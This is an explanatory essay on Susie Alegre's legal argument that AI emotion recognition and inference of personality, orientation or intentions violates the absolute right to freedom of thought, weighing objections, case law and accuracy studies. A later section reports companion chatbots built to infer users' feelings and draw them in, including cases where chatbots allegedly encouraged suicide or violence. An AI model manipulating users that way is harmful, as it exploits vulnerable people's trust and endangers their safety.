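# Susie Alegre on emotion recognition and AI inference of inner states

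## Emotion recognition systems and the right to freedom of thought

Emotion recognition systems use computers to infer what people feel from signs such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Related systems infer personality or intentions. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer from the Isle of Man, argues that such systems intrude on freedom of thought. International law protects the inner part of that freedom as strictly as it protects people from torture. She bases her argument on the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, treaties that governments drafted when this technology barely existed.

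Alegre studied French and philosophy at Edinburgh and qualified as a barrister in 1997. According to her Garden Court Chambers profile, *Dr Susie Alegre*, she began in criminal and extradition law, then moved into policy, working for the legal reform group JUSTICE, for Amnesty International and, on human rights and counter-terrorism, for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. She was the Isle of Man's Interception of Communications Commissioner from 2014 to 2022, and she sits on the commission that oversees Interpol's files. She became interested in freedom of thought in early 2017, when she read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that offered "behavioural microtargeting". The firm claimed to work out voters' personalities from their online data and tailor messages to each of them. She told Dawn Walter (2022), in *An interview with Susie Alegre*, that she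 found the idea "viscerally disturbing" and thought it went beyond privacy. In 2017 she set out the legal problem in *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, published in the *European Human Rights Law Review*. She completed a doctorate in human rights law in 2021 and then wrote two books for general readers, *Freedom to Think* (2022) and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024), the second about AI and human rights more widely.

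### How an emotion recognition system works

Emotion recognition is part of affective computing, a field that the computer scientist Rosalind Picard named in 1997 and that covers machines that recognise, interpret or simulate feelings. Prégent's doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden, *Emotional privacy* (2026), describes how emotion recognition grew out of research on faces and then spread to other signals.

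Emotion recognition starts with a sensor. In early systems this was nearly always a camera pointed at a face. Now it may also be a microphone, a wristband that measures pulse and skin conductance, or a headset that picks up electrical activity in the brain, and many products combine several of these. Kopernica, a platform that Neurologyca launched in 2025, uses cameras and microphones and tracks more than 790 points on the body.

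Software then reduces the signal to features, which are measurements that a program can compare. For faces, the classic scheme is psychologist Paul Ekman's Facial Action Coding System, which breaks an expression into separate muscle movements. A program can locate key points on the face and calculate how far each has moved from its resting position. Ekman also held that a few basic emotions each produce their own facial pattern, which is the same worldwide. Other psychologists have disputed this, but for more than a decade most emotion recognition companies cited it as the scientific basis for their products.

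A model turns the features into a result. In the oldest designs, a programmer writes the rules by hand. Prégent gives the example of a rule that outputs "surprise" whenever the heart rate exceeds 120, the eyes are wide and the mouth is open. Machine learning replaces such rules with statistics. Engineers supply many examples labelled "happy", "angry" and so on, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers now prefer deep learning, in which training also determines which patterns in the raw image or sound go with which label, so engineers no longer need to choose most of the features. However, even the engineers may be unable to explain why the model labelled a particular face "angry".

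The customer sees a label or a set of scores that change from moment to moment, such as 80% afraid, 10% surprised, 5% sad and 5% angry. Some systems instead place a person on scales such as valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the person). A product for schools may rate how attentive pupils are.

A score of "80% afraid" reflects how closely the signal resembles examples that somebody labelled "afraid", so it depends heavily on those labels. Nobody can check such a label just by looking at a photograph, as they could with the label "dog". Developers therefore rely on annotators who judge from the outside, on people's own reports of what they felt, or on some stand-in measure. Many of the early image collections showed people acting out an emotion on instruction. Newer ones contain more spontaneous behaviour, on video and with sound, but Prégent points out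 that the labels remain assumptions about what the person felt. How accurate the systems are despite this is a separate and contested question.

### Personality, intentions and typical uses

Because personality traits are supposed to last for years, while an emotion may pass in seconds, systems that infer personality tend to use records of behaviour built up over time and may not need a camera. Alegre gives two early examples in *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*. In 2015, researchers at Cambridge reported that a computer analysis of people's Facebook likes gave more insight into their personalities than their close friends and family had. In late 2016, the car insurer Admiral planned to price young drivers' policies partly on their Facebook posts. Drivers who wrote short sentences, used lists and arranged to meet friends at a fixed time would count as conscientious. Those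 who often used exclamation marks, "always" or "never" could count as overconfident. Facebook refused to give Admiral access.

Inferring intentions is different again because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Operators install "aggression detectors" in stations, hospitals, prisons and shops to pick out people who may be about to turn violent. Prégent also describes systems that flag visitors to sporting or cultural events as "pre-criminal" from their faces, gait or eye movements, after which staff may remove them. Such predictions are very hard to check, because once staff have removed someone from a stadium, nobody will find out whether that person would have become violent.

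Ordinary face recognition, which only establishes who somebody is, does none of this. In the interview with Walter, Alegre distinguished software that recognises you as you from software that interprets who you are on a deeper level. The European Union's 2024 AI Act limits the term "emotion recognition system" to systems that make inferences from biometric data, so a system like Admiral's, which worked from written posts, would fall outside it.

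In classrooms, emotion recognition software estimates for teachers how engaged their pupils are, and some schools and employers assign people emotional scores. Recruiters use it to judge whether a candidate suits a job. Shops analyse customers' reactions, and Alegre told Emma Park, then editor of the *Freethinker*, that companies in Spain sell emotion recognition for this purpose. The iBorderCTRL project and the AVATAR system used it to screen travellers at borders. Other applications have a more obvious benefit for the person observed, such as stopping a drowsy driver from driving or helping a doctor diagnose Parkinson's disease or depression. Prégent collects market estimates that value the industry at about $20 billion in 2020 and more than $130 billion by 2030.

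### The right in the two treaties

Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 18 of the International Covenant both give everyone the right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion", and both protect the freedom to manifest a religion or belief in worship, teaching, practice and observance. The second paragraph of Article 9 lets governments restrict only the freedom to *manifest* one's religion or beliefs, and only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for public safety, public order, health, morals or the rights of others. Nothing in the article permits a restriction on having a religion or belief. Article 18 has the same structure and also bans coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief.

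Lawyers divide the right into the *forum internum*, which covers what goes on in a person's mind, and the *forum externum*, which covers what the person says or does about it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), written by the court's registry, describes the right to hold a belief as "absolute and unconditional", meaning that a state may not dictate what people believe or take coercive steps to make them change their minds. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2021), in *The right to freedom of thought in the European convention on human rights*, also read the article as absolute while the integrity of the inner life is at stake and qualified once a thought takes some outward form. Caroline Roberts (2019) challenged such a clean division in a Bristol doctoral thesis that examined all the Article 9 case law.

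Privacy and the ban on torture show the difference between a qualified and an absolute right. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, but a government may interfere with it where the law provides for this and the interference is necessary for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime. If the police tap a suspect's telephone, a court will ask whether the tap had a legal basis, what its purpose was and whether it was proportionate to that purpose, and the police may well win. In a torture case, the court asks only whether the treatment amounted to torture. If it did, it is unlawful, even in an emergency and however many lives it saved.

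Article 4 of the Covenant, a United Nations treaty, allows governments to suspend some rights during a national emergency, including the right to privacy in Article 17. They may not suspend the ban on torture in Article 7 or any part of Article 18.

The absolute protection of the *forum internum* gives lawyers a very strong argument, and it also makes the definition of interference more important. Because an interference with an absolute right can never be justified, as an interference with privacy can, the whole dispute is about whether one occurred. Alegre saw in 2017 that since a practice that crosses the threshold cannot be permissible, somebody has to say where the threshold is, and hardly anybody had tried.

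The fullest official statement on Article 18 is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22 (48) (art. 18)* (1993). The Committee is the expert body that monitors the Covenant, and its general comments explain how it interprets particular articles. It called the right "far-reaching and profound" and wrote that it covers thoughts "on all matters". It also said that Article 18 does not permit "any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought and conscience. It concluded from the ban on coercion and the right to privacy that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". Much of the rest of the comment concerns religion, including worship, conversion, religious schooling and state churches.

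The courts, too, have dealt mostly with religion and conviction. The Strasbourg court protects a conviction under Article 9 only if it reaches a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Pacifism and veganism have qualified, but in 2021 the court held that Pastafarianism, a parody religion, did not. When Alegre reviewed the case law in 2017, she found no judgment of the court that dealt directly with thought, as opposed to religion, conscience or belief. The closest precedent was a decision in a Finnish case, *Salonen*, by the European Commission of Human Rights, which formerly screened cases for the court. The Commission accepted that a parent's wish to give a child a particular name came within freedom of thought, because the concept of thought is so comprehensive.

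With so little from the courts, Alegre took her working definition from a textbook. The Dutch legal scholar Ben Vermeulen, in a 2006 commentary on Article 9, had divided the right into three elements, and she has used them ever since, most recently with Aaron Shull in CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank:

- People may keep their thoughts private, and nobody may coerce them into revealing them.
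- Nobody may manipulate their thoughts, whether by indoctrination or by working on the subconscious mind.
- Nobody may penalise them for their thoughts alone.

Neither treaty contains this list, and some parts of it have more support than others. The rule on privacy of thought appears nearly word for word in General Comment 22. On penalties, the UN Human Rights Committee condemned using criminal sanctions to make people abandon their beliefs, and policies that have the same effect by restricting access to education, medical care or employment. The rule against manipulation has the least support, since the Committee wrote about coercion and did not discuss influence that a person fails to notice. Alegre and Shull accept that not every influence on someone's thinking violates the right, and they leave the line between lawful influence and unlawful manipulation to be drawn case by case.

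## Alegre's argument and her case for a ban

A rule against making people reveal their thoughts is easy to apply when an interrogator has to make them talk. Emotion recognition needs no interrogator, and nobody asks the shopper or the pupil anything. Alegre argues that it breaks the rule all the same. She has made her case in pieces, in articles and interviews from 2017 on. Put together, it runs as follows:

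1. Freedom of thought protects a person's whole inner life, which includes emotions as well as opinions and beliefs.
2. People have a right to decide how much of that inner life they reveal. A system that infers someone's feelings without their real consent takes something they have not chosen to reveal, and so interferes with the right.
3. Because the right is absolute, no purpose can justify an interference with it.
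4. Governments must protect people from companies that interfere, as well as refrain from interfering themselves.
5. Governments must therefore prohibit such uses. Regulating them is not enough.

Alegre's wording on emotions has become firmer. In 2017 she wrote that "thought" is "potentially broad" and could include emotional states, such as how she feels about Monday mornings, as well as her choice of socks and her views on capital punishment. In *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, Alegre (2020) described the right to freedom of thought as covering "the thoughts and feelings we experience in our inner world". She dropped the qualifier "potentially" without citing a new ruling for the change.

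The argument depends most on the step from feelings to inferences about feelings, because General Comment 22 refers to compelling people to reveal their thoughts, and a camera in a shop does not compel anyone. Alegre was cautious about this step in 2017, when she called the use of data to read people's characters and moods "arguably" an interference. She distinguished between what people show and what others infer from it. Someone may be happy for the world to know that they liked a post about Salvador Dalí and another about kittens, but much less happy for a company to infer their psychological traits from those likes. The same could be true of faces. A man who frowns at a price tag in view of other customers has not agreed to let software record him as angry.

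Human rights treaties bind states, so Alegre also has to explain how they apply to companies. In a 2023 Carnegie Council podcast, she explained this to interviewer Hilary Sutcliffe with the case of a woman badly injured by stray dogs in Bucharest. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian government had violated the woman's rights because it knew about the dogs and failed to act, even though it had not set them on her.

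Data protection law, by contrast, allows organisations to process personal data under certain conditions. The right to data protection "is not an absolute right", according to the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A company may, for instance, rely on its own "legitimate interest" in using the data. In December 2020 Alegre told Fairbrother, in *Freedom of Thought, the Forgotten Right with Susie Alegre*, that an interest cannot be legitimate if it violates a fundamental right. She gave Walter an example from advertising. A camping website may show its readers an advertisement for tents, but working out that someone scrolling at three in the morning feels low and offering them online gambling is quite different. A data protection lawyer would ask which data the gambling firm used and what it had told the user, whereas Alegre would forbid this kind of targeting whatever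 data it used.

Alegre does not want a new right for this purpose. In 2017 she objected to other scholars' proposal for a right to "mental self-determination", which would allow limits, arguing that it would dilute the absolute protection people already have.

### A video job interview

Recruitment is one of her recurring examples. Some employers use software to assess video interviews, and Alegre told Sutcliffe that it judges candidates more by their body language, tone of voice and choice of words than by what they say. Suppose an applicant for a sales job records her answers at home. The software rates her low on enthusiasm and high on anxiety, and the employer rejects her.

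The applicant chose to tell the employer about her last job but not about her anxiety, which she may have worked hard to hide. In Alegre's view, if the software correctly inferred that she was anxious, it breached her right to keep her thoughts private.

The employer has also penalised her, because she lost the job over what she felt, or what the software inferred she felt, rather than anything she did. This applies even if the inference was wrong, since Alegre told Sutcliffe that nobody may be penalised "for what someone else thinks you think". The applicant will find it hard to challenge the decision. In a later interview, The Breaker's *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, Alegre pointed out that rejected candidates never learn what about them led to the decision. They cannot tell whether the cause was an unlawful inference or plain discrimination. Discrimination is a real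 risk because accent, posture and the way a person looks at a camera often reflect class and background.

Manipulation is harder to find in hiring, because scoring a candidate does not change what she thinks. Alegre is concerned about what the employer can do afterwards. She told Park that people who know what you are thinking, or believe they do, can manipulate you more easily. A successful applicant starts work for an employer that already has a profile of her anxieties. Alegre has described management software that uses "nudges" to keep workers nervous about whether they will have a job tomorrow.

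### Why she holds that accuracy does not matter

Alegre objects to the software even if it cannot really detect anxiety and so may seem to reveal nothing about the applicant. When Park asked her how effective emotion recognition is, she said that it was difficult to know and immediately turned to its effects on people.

Alegre's most frequent comparison is with witch trials. In her example, a witchfinder arrives in a seventeenth-century Scottish village and infers from a wart and a black cat that a woman is a witch. The woman is burned, though she has never had "a witchy thought" in her life. Alegre adds that the drafters of the human rights treaties understood this danger. The analogy strongly supports the rule against penalising people for their thoughts. It offers less support for the privacy of thought, because a false inference can ruin a woman's life without revealing any of her thoughts.

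Software said to detect sexual orientation from a photograph is her modern equivalent. Where homosexuality is a crime, the police could arrest a man based on its output, and in some countries he could face execution. She told The Breaker that he could be punished whether or not the inference was correct. She made a similar point to Sutcliffe about software that is supposed to read political opinions from faces. A polling station could scan voters at the door, and officials might use the results to find problems with some voters' registration.

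A system can also do harm before anyone acts on its results. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, people watched by telescreens in their homes learn to keep their faces blank. Alegre told Park that people living with emotion recognition would likewise learn to keep "a bland, contented look". She had earlier told Sutcliffe about a company whose technology let staff into a meeting room only if they were smiling. She thinks the effect goes beyond facial expressions, because people who fear that someone can read their thoughts become afraid to think them. If so, the system's accuracy hardly matters, and a dummy camera might have the same effect as a real one if people believed it was real. But the strength of the effect among actual pupils or employees would have to be measured, and in these interviews she relied on a novel and a few anecdotes.

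Alegre argues that a practice can be unlawful because of its purpose. She told Fairbrother that she was sure of the intention behind political microtargeting but not of its effectiveness, and that its legality depended on the intention. In the 2024 CIGI report, she and Shull wrote that a practice may interfere with a right "even if it does not actually work", since the threat of mind-reading may be as potent as its application. Both statements come from discussions of manipulation. The mention of mind-reading suggests that Alegre and Shull would apply the point to inference too, but they did not argue that it applies.

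Alegre thinks such tools are dangerous whether or not they work, so she also objects to building them as a warning. Researchers who have published software for detecting sexual orientation often say they wanted to show how dangerous such software could be. Alegre told Walter that this was "possibly laudable" but did not absolve them of the consequences, because they had released the technology. Researchers may not design a project to find out which torture techniques work, and she thinks research designed to violate freedom of thought should not happen either. She wants ethics reviews to look much further ahead and consider what others could do with the results.

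### Consent

The applicant in the video interview probably ticked a consent box, which Alegre gives several reasons not to take seriously. In 2017 she wrote that people can hardly give informed consent when companies keep finding new uses for the data and write terms that nobody is meant to read. She told Park that she had written a book on the subject and still did not know where her own data went. An applicant who refuses the software may also have to give up the job, and in the CIGI report Alegre and Shull wrote that consent given "under pressure, or for a high price" is not really consent.

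Alegre and Shull left some room for consent. Free and informed consent may mean that no interference took place, as when someone willingly tells a friend what they think. But nobody can consent to slavery or torture, and Alegre and Shull hold that nobody can waive freedom of thought either. They wrote that once a practice clearly crosses the threshold in all or most circumstances, consent "will no longer be a ...".

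The scope of a ban therefore depends on whether emotion recognition crosses the threshold even when people consent to it. A patient might freely agree to let a doctor analyse her face for signs of depression. If consent can prevent an interference, the law should permit this but forbid emotion recognition in the job interview; otherwise, it should forbid both. In 2017 Alegre seemed closer to accepting consent, at least for social networks, where she wanted people to have a real choice to opt in or out of algorithms that interpret their activity.

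### The call for a ban

By March 2024 she had moved to the stricter answer, telling Park that emotion recognition "needs to be banned". She considered it plainly an attempt at mind-reading that takes away people's power to keep their thoughts to themselves. She mentioned shops, schools and workplaces, and noted that the EU had just prohibited it in schools and workplaces. She made no exception for medicine or road safety. Her call for a ban was unconditional, whereas a year earlier she had told Sutcliffe that political microtargeting "has to be banned" if it interfered with freedom of thought.

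*Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind* (Rinaldi, 2027) also uses Article 9 as the basis for an absolute prohibition of emotional AI.

Alegre also told Park that the technology is "probably illegal" in Britain already, if the Human Rights Act is applied to existing legislation. The Act, passed in 1998, brought the main Convention rights into British law. She explained in *Righting AI with Susie Alegre* (Nevala, 2024) that it guides the interpretation of other laws and binds public bodies, so people can ask a court to review how a school or an immigration department uses AI. A claim against a shop or a private employer would be less direct, because the claimant would have to rely on another law, interpreted in light of the Act, or on the state's duty to protect people. Alegre cited no judgment for her view. She told The Breaker that the cost and risk of going to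 court to enforce rules are often a bigger problem than a lack of rules.

In May 2022, two years before her call for a ban, Alegre was more guarded. She told Walter that many of the issues in *Freedom to Think* "wouldn't necessarily amount to a violation" of the right in the strict legal sense. She wanted to flag "a direction of travel" and to work out where the limits should be. According to Prospect's review, the book's examples include headbands that monitored the concentration of 10,000 Chinese schoolchildren, and an electronic billboard in Mexico whose cameras let political strategists analyse how passers-by responded to campaign messages. She did not tell Walter which examples she meant, so it is unclear whether the concession covers emotion recognition. If it does, her main argument fails for those uses, because the absolute right requires a ban only where an interference has occurred.

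Alegre also makes an argument that does not depend on proving harm. In 2017 she invoked the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law. She used UNESCO's definition, which calls for action to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". She has since pointed out that European legislators banned subliminal advertising, which flashes up messages too briefly for viewers to notice, without waiting for proof that it works.

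The precautionary argument seems to me the safer of the two, but it has a cost.

Under UNESCO's definition, governments should also keep their measures proportionate to the possible harm and consider the good and bad consequences of acting. A government could then weigh the lives a drowsiness detector saves against the risk to drivers' inner freedom, which an absolute right does not allow.

### The test that Alegre and Shull proposed

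In their CIGI report, published in the same year as the call for a ban, Alegre and Shull favoured deciding case by case. They discussed four technologies: persuasive social media feeds, eye-tracking, AI that decodes brain scans, and brain implants. Emotion recognition is not among them. Eye-tracking comes closest, and they noted that it can help disabled people control devices and doctors detect Parkinson's disease, but also that marketers use it to measure shoppers' attention. They worried about missing safeguards but did not ask for a ban.

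Their test is meant to separate lawful influence from unlawful manipulation. They began with criteria that Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, had published in 2021. He asked whether the person consented, whether the influencer concealed the influence, whether one side had much more power, and whether harm resulted. Alegre and Shull treated concealment as evidence of intent and counted unlawful manipulation as a harm in itself. They wanted a fuller test that would also consider:

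- how widely an organisation applies the practice, how intensely and for how long;
- whether the people affected know about it and can understand its impact;
- whether its designers meant it to bypass people's rational faculties;
- whether it targets particular biases or vulnerabilities;
- whether people can, in practice, say no.

The video interview does badly on several of these points. The employer has far more power than the applicant, who cannot easily refuse and is unlikely to understand how the software scores her. But it makes little sense to ask whether the software bypasses her reason, since it observes her and does not try to persuade her. The report contains no comparable test for inference, which a court would need to rule on emotion recognition.

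Alegre and Shull asked the UN Human Rights Committee to set out the test in a new general comment, with examples of impermissible technologies, because they thought waiting for the courts would take too long. In a 2024 draft report on neurotechnology, an advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body made up of governments, also called for an updated comment. It is not clear whether the Human Rights Committee has taken up the request. The Council adopted its first detailed resolution devoted to AI and human rights on 6 October 2026. Yuval Shany's summary of it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* lists privacy and freedom of opinion among the rights the resolution treats as at risk, but not freedom of thought. A Council resolution could not replace a general comment, since interpreting the Covenant is the Committee's job.

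### From emotion recognition to companion chatbots

Alegre's second book, *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024), has chapters on killer robots, sex robots, care robots, robot justice, and robot writers and artists, but none devoted to emotion recognition. The classroom headbands and the Mexican billboard come from *Freedom to Think*. The newer book presents emotional AI largely as technology that simulates a relationship. Rausch (2024), reviewing the book, describes a chapter on care that discusses PARO, a fluffy robot seal that keeps patients company in Japanese care homes while its sensors and microphones record them. In a passage that Goodreads reproduces in *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs Quotes*, Alegre asks "So basically a dog?" after a researcher explains the therapeutic benefits of a robot that could interact emotionally with people.

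She told Nevala that the growth of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, lover or therapist, surprised her while she was researching the book. She wrote it partly because a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot about climate change.

Users choose to tell a companion chatbot about their feelings, so it is harder to say that the company has taken something they did not want to reveal. Alegre's complaint about these products is mainly that they are manipulative. She told The Breaker that companies design them to infer what is going on inside a user's head and to use those inferences to draw the user in further. In her view, anything that purports to replace human interaction is manipulative, however harmless what it says may be, so she has little faith in "guardrails" such as safety prompts that appear when a user mentions suicide.

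Alegre (2024), in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection*, proposed that governments ban the sale of AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships", with heavy penalties for companies that try to get round it. She also mentioned to Nevala a narrower ban, on selling companion AI to anyone under 18.

Her evidence consists of individual cases. The Belgian man's widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. Families in the United States have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a 14-year-old boy's suicide and over conversations that allegedly encouraged another child to harm himself or kill his parents. At a sentencing hearing in Britain, a prosecutor read out messages in which an "AI girlfriend" appeared to encourage a man who planned to kill the Queen. These cases are grave, but they cannot show how common such harm is or how many users benefit. Alegre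 nevertheless concluded that the harm is "far outweighing any purported benefit to our societies". Her case against chatbots weighs harms against benefits, but her argument against emotion recognition rests on an absolute right, which does not allow such weighing.

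## Objections to her argument and the evidence on them

The objections to Alegre's argument concentrate on whether emotion recognition interferes with freedom of thought at all.

### Reading a face that anyone can see

People read each other's faces all day, and nobody thinks a shop assistant who notices a customer's frown has violated an absolute right. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made a similar point about street cameras. He argued that any moral difference between a camera and a neighbour watching the street from her window must lie in how each operates, and he could find none. He later applied the same reasoning to machines that read minds. Prégent treats this as a main objection to her own view.

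Two of Ryberg's critics focused on the watcher's power. Annabelle Lever replied that, unlike a neighbour, the state can coerce people and owes them a democratic justification. Benjamin Goold stressed that institutions can monitor people systematically and keep the records. These are good reasons to regulate who may watch and what they may store, but privacy law can already do that.

Prégent locates the difference between human and machine emotion recognition in the reading itself. When one person reads another's face, they are guessing within a conversation, and the other person can put on a brave smile or correct a mistake. A machine treats the same smile as data for a diagnosis. She accepts that the change may look gradual, but argues that small improvements can eventually produce a different practice, as when phones became pocket computers on which calls were a minor feature. However,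 she assumes that "fully functional" systems are by definition a different practice, and this is not obviously true of a system that reads faces worse than a perceptive colleague.

Even if machines do something new, an absolute right to freedom of thought need not forbid it. Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2022) that the qualified rights to privacy and freedom of expression already protect mental privacy, and that giving it absolute protection requires "a compelling justification". They give the example of witnesses, whom courts order to say what they know about a crime. Knowledge is a mental state, so courts could not do this if nobody could ever be compelled to reveal one. Psychiatrists also sometimes medicate patients against their will to change delusional beliefs. Anyone who accepts these practices must either allow exceptions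 to the right or hold that it covers less than the whole mind.

Ligthart and colleagues suggest that whether a mental state gets absolute protection could depend partly on its importance. Political opinions might get that protection, while a choice of socks would not. Alegre used socks as an example in 2017 to show how much the right covers.

It is less clear whether emotions count as thought. Ahmed Shaheed, the UN Special Rapporteur whose criteria Alegre and Shull borrowed, consulted experts for his 2021 report on freedom of thought, and they disagreed. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany told him that a thought is a product of thinking with "rich" content, which excludes emotions and preferences. Others held that emotions are part of thinking because they make a person more likely to have one thought than another.

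Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, argues that the European Court of Human Rights has already narrowed the right. The court words its threshold of seriousness and importance to cover thoughts as well as religious beliefs. Since Article 9 protects outward manifestation only for religion and belief, Ligthart reasons that the court must mean the threshold to apply to unexpressed thoughts too. Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, replies that the threshold comes from cases about conduct, in which believers sought exemptions from general rules such as military service. He argues that courts have to limit such exemptions but have no similar reason to limit the protection of private thoughts, which usually affect nobody else.

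Bublitz nevertheless wants a narrow right. He thinks *Salonen*, the Finnish decision about a child's name, is too broad. He would ask how serious the interference is, considering both how important the thought is and how intrusive the method is. Ligthart's test excludes a shopper's annoyance at a price from the right altogether. Under Bublitz's test, the use of a hidden camera might count in the shopper's favour, but the triviality of the annoyance would count against her. Alegre's general ban requires every use of emotion recognition to violate the right, but under either test some uses would not.

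### What the courts have decided

The European Court's rulings on people who had to disclose their religion give Alegre better support. In *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), a lawyer taking his oath of office had to reveal that he was not an Orthodox Christian. The court found a violation, holding that a state may not make people act in ways that could let others infer whether they hold religious beliefs. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), a man objected to the box for religion on identity cards. By then, citizens could ask to leave it blank, but the court thought a blank would itself set them apart. It also placed the right not to disclose one's beliefs within the *forum internum*.

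The court already accepts that an inference can amount to disclosure. But both cases involved religion, and in both the state required something of the person, whereas a shop with a camera requires nothing of its customers. The rulings would help most against an official system that works out people's convictions, such as the polling-station scanner Alegre imagines. The court has separately described an intention to vote for a particular party as a thought belonging to the *forum internum*.

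In judgment 76/2019, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed parties to collect data on people's political opinions for their election campaigns. The country's ombudsman, who brought the case, had warned that such political profiling could "modulate, or even manipulate, political opinions". Alegre told Walter that it was the only case she knew of in which a court had considered an equivalent of freedom of thought in this way. The equivalent in the Spanish constitution is "ideological freedom", and Shaheed also reads the judgment as recognising a threat to it.

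The judges annulled the provision, however, because it breached the right to data protection. Parliament had not specified the public interest that justified the collection or set adequate limits and safeguards. Courts reason this way about qualified rights, and the ruling left parliament free to pass a new law that fixed these faults, whereas Alegre would rule out the practice itself.

### What the drafters had in mind

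Alegre says that the drafters of human rights law foresaw the problem of inference, but she does not always credit the same people. She told Park it was the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1948 text on which both treaties build. She told Walter it was "the drafters of international human rights law". In the Carnegie Council podcast, she said the drafters had recognised that inferences may interfere with the right "whether or not they are correct".

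Published accounts of the drafting do not support this. According to Shaheed, the delegates who wrote the Declaration briefly debated what freedom of thought covers, but the records contain no explanation of what "thought" means. The victims the delegates typically had in mind were free thinkers, scientists and dissidents. Ligthart writes that early drafts protected only religion and conscience, and that the delegates added thought to cover political, philosophical and scientific views.

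The European Convention has a similar history. Benziger (2024) recounts in *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention* that the first draft mentioned only religious belief. The French politician Pierre-Henri Teitgen proposed copying the Declaration's wording. He wanted to protect people from "confessions" that a state forces out of them, and from police methods that deprive suspects of control over their minds.

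A forced confession, like a false inference, can attribute to prisoners thoughts they never had. But no delegate in these accounts discusses inference itself. Shaheed agrees with Alegre that punishing people for inferred thoughts can violate the right even if the inference is wrong, but he bases this on the right's absolute character and does not attribute it to the drafters.

In the same podcast, Alegre said that what matters is what the concepts in a treaty mean today, so her argument does not depend on what the drafters intended. She gave the example of the Isle of Man, where courts still sentenced young men to birching in the 1970s. The European Court condemned the practice as degrading, although most of the Convention's drafters would have thought corporal punishment normal. A court could extend freedom of thought to inferred emotions in the same way, but none has yet done so.

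### How well the systems work

Alegre gave her Twitter data to a website that infers personality, and it wrongly classified her as a man in his thirties.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examined whether people who feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise reliably make the expected face, and whether that face occurs only with that emotion. People scowled when angry and smiled when happy more often than chance would predict. But according to Barrett, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating. The review is older than today's models, but better software cannot overcome this problem by studying the face alone, because the limit is in the evidence that faces provide. A system that also uses voice, pulse and context might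 do better.

Most recent tests instead measure whether a model chooses the same label as human observers. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, includes results on DFEW, a set of film clips that annotators sorted into six emotions and "neutral". Emotion-LLaMA, a language model adapted for this task, chose the annotators' label for 59% of clips without training on the set and 77% after training. The trained version matched their labels on 93% of the happy clips, 44% of the fearful ones and only 3% of those labelled as disgust. General-purpose models without special training did worse than specialised ones.

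In *MME-Emotion* (2025), a test with more than 6,000 video clips, the best of 20 models scored only 39.3% on recognition. Some low scores may result from flaws in the tests. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) revisits a set of pictures that had each been labelled with one correct emotion. People judged every candidate emotion for each picture, and their answers showed that some of the original labels were inaccurate and had made models look worse than they were. The corrected labels still come from observers, however. In user studies, people sometimes preferred a large model's answer to the official one. The older GPT-4o could also beat the newer GPT-5.1, so general progress in AI does not automatically carry over to this task.

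Researchers can check inferences about sexual orientation and politics more reliably, because people state these themselves. Wang and Kosinski (2018) used photographs from a dating site. From photographs of one gay and one straight man, their model identified the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges. For women, the figures were 71% and 54%. In a 2021 study of more than a million people, Kosinski's model correctly distinguished liberals from conservatives in 72% of pairs, compared with 55% for humans.

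Choosing between two people is much easier than finding a few in a crowd. Wang and Kosinski also simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. If police used it as Alegre fears, most of the men they arrested would be straight. Other researchers have argued that such models rely largely on glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle. If so, the models would be detecting how people present themselves more than anything hidden.

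The evidence on personality is weaker. Kachur and colleagues (2020) trained a model on selfies from about 12,000 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire. The model's scores correlated with the questionnaire results at 0.24 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 2025, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue scored the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates in a similar way and found that the scores helped predict pay and seniority. This may only show that employers already favour certain faces, though an employer might take it as a reason to buy the software.

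The errors also differ by race. Shaheed cites a 2018 study in which some emotion recognition systems labelled black faces as angry twice as often as white faces.

### Whether a system that fails can violate the right

As in the witch trials, a false inference can get people punished without revealing what they think. Shaheed likewise writes that predictive systems do not reveal "actual" thoughts, but he reports the argument that they lead to punishment for inferred thoughts whether or not they breach mental privacy. Chinese authorities, for example, reportedly use emotion detection to infer "criminal" states of mind, which can lead to sanctions.

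The Carnegie Council podcast contains a stronger example than the witch trials. An Indian court convicted a woman of murder after it treated a test of her brain activity as evidence that she was lying. The conviction was later overturned. If the test was worthless, it did not reveal her thoughts, but the court still punished her because of what the test supposedly showed about them.

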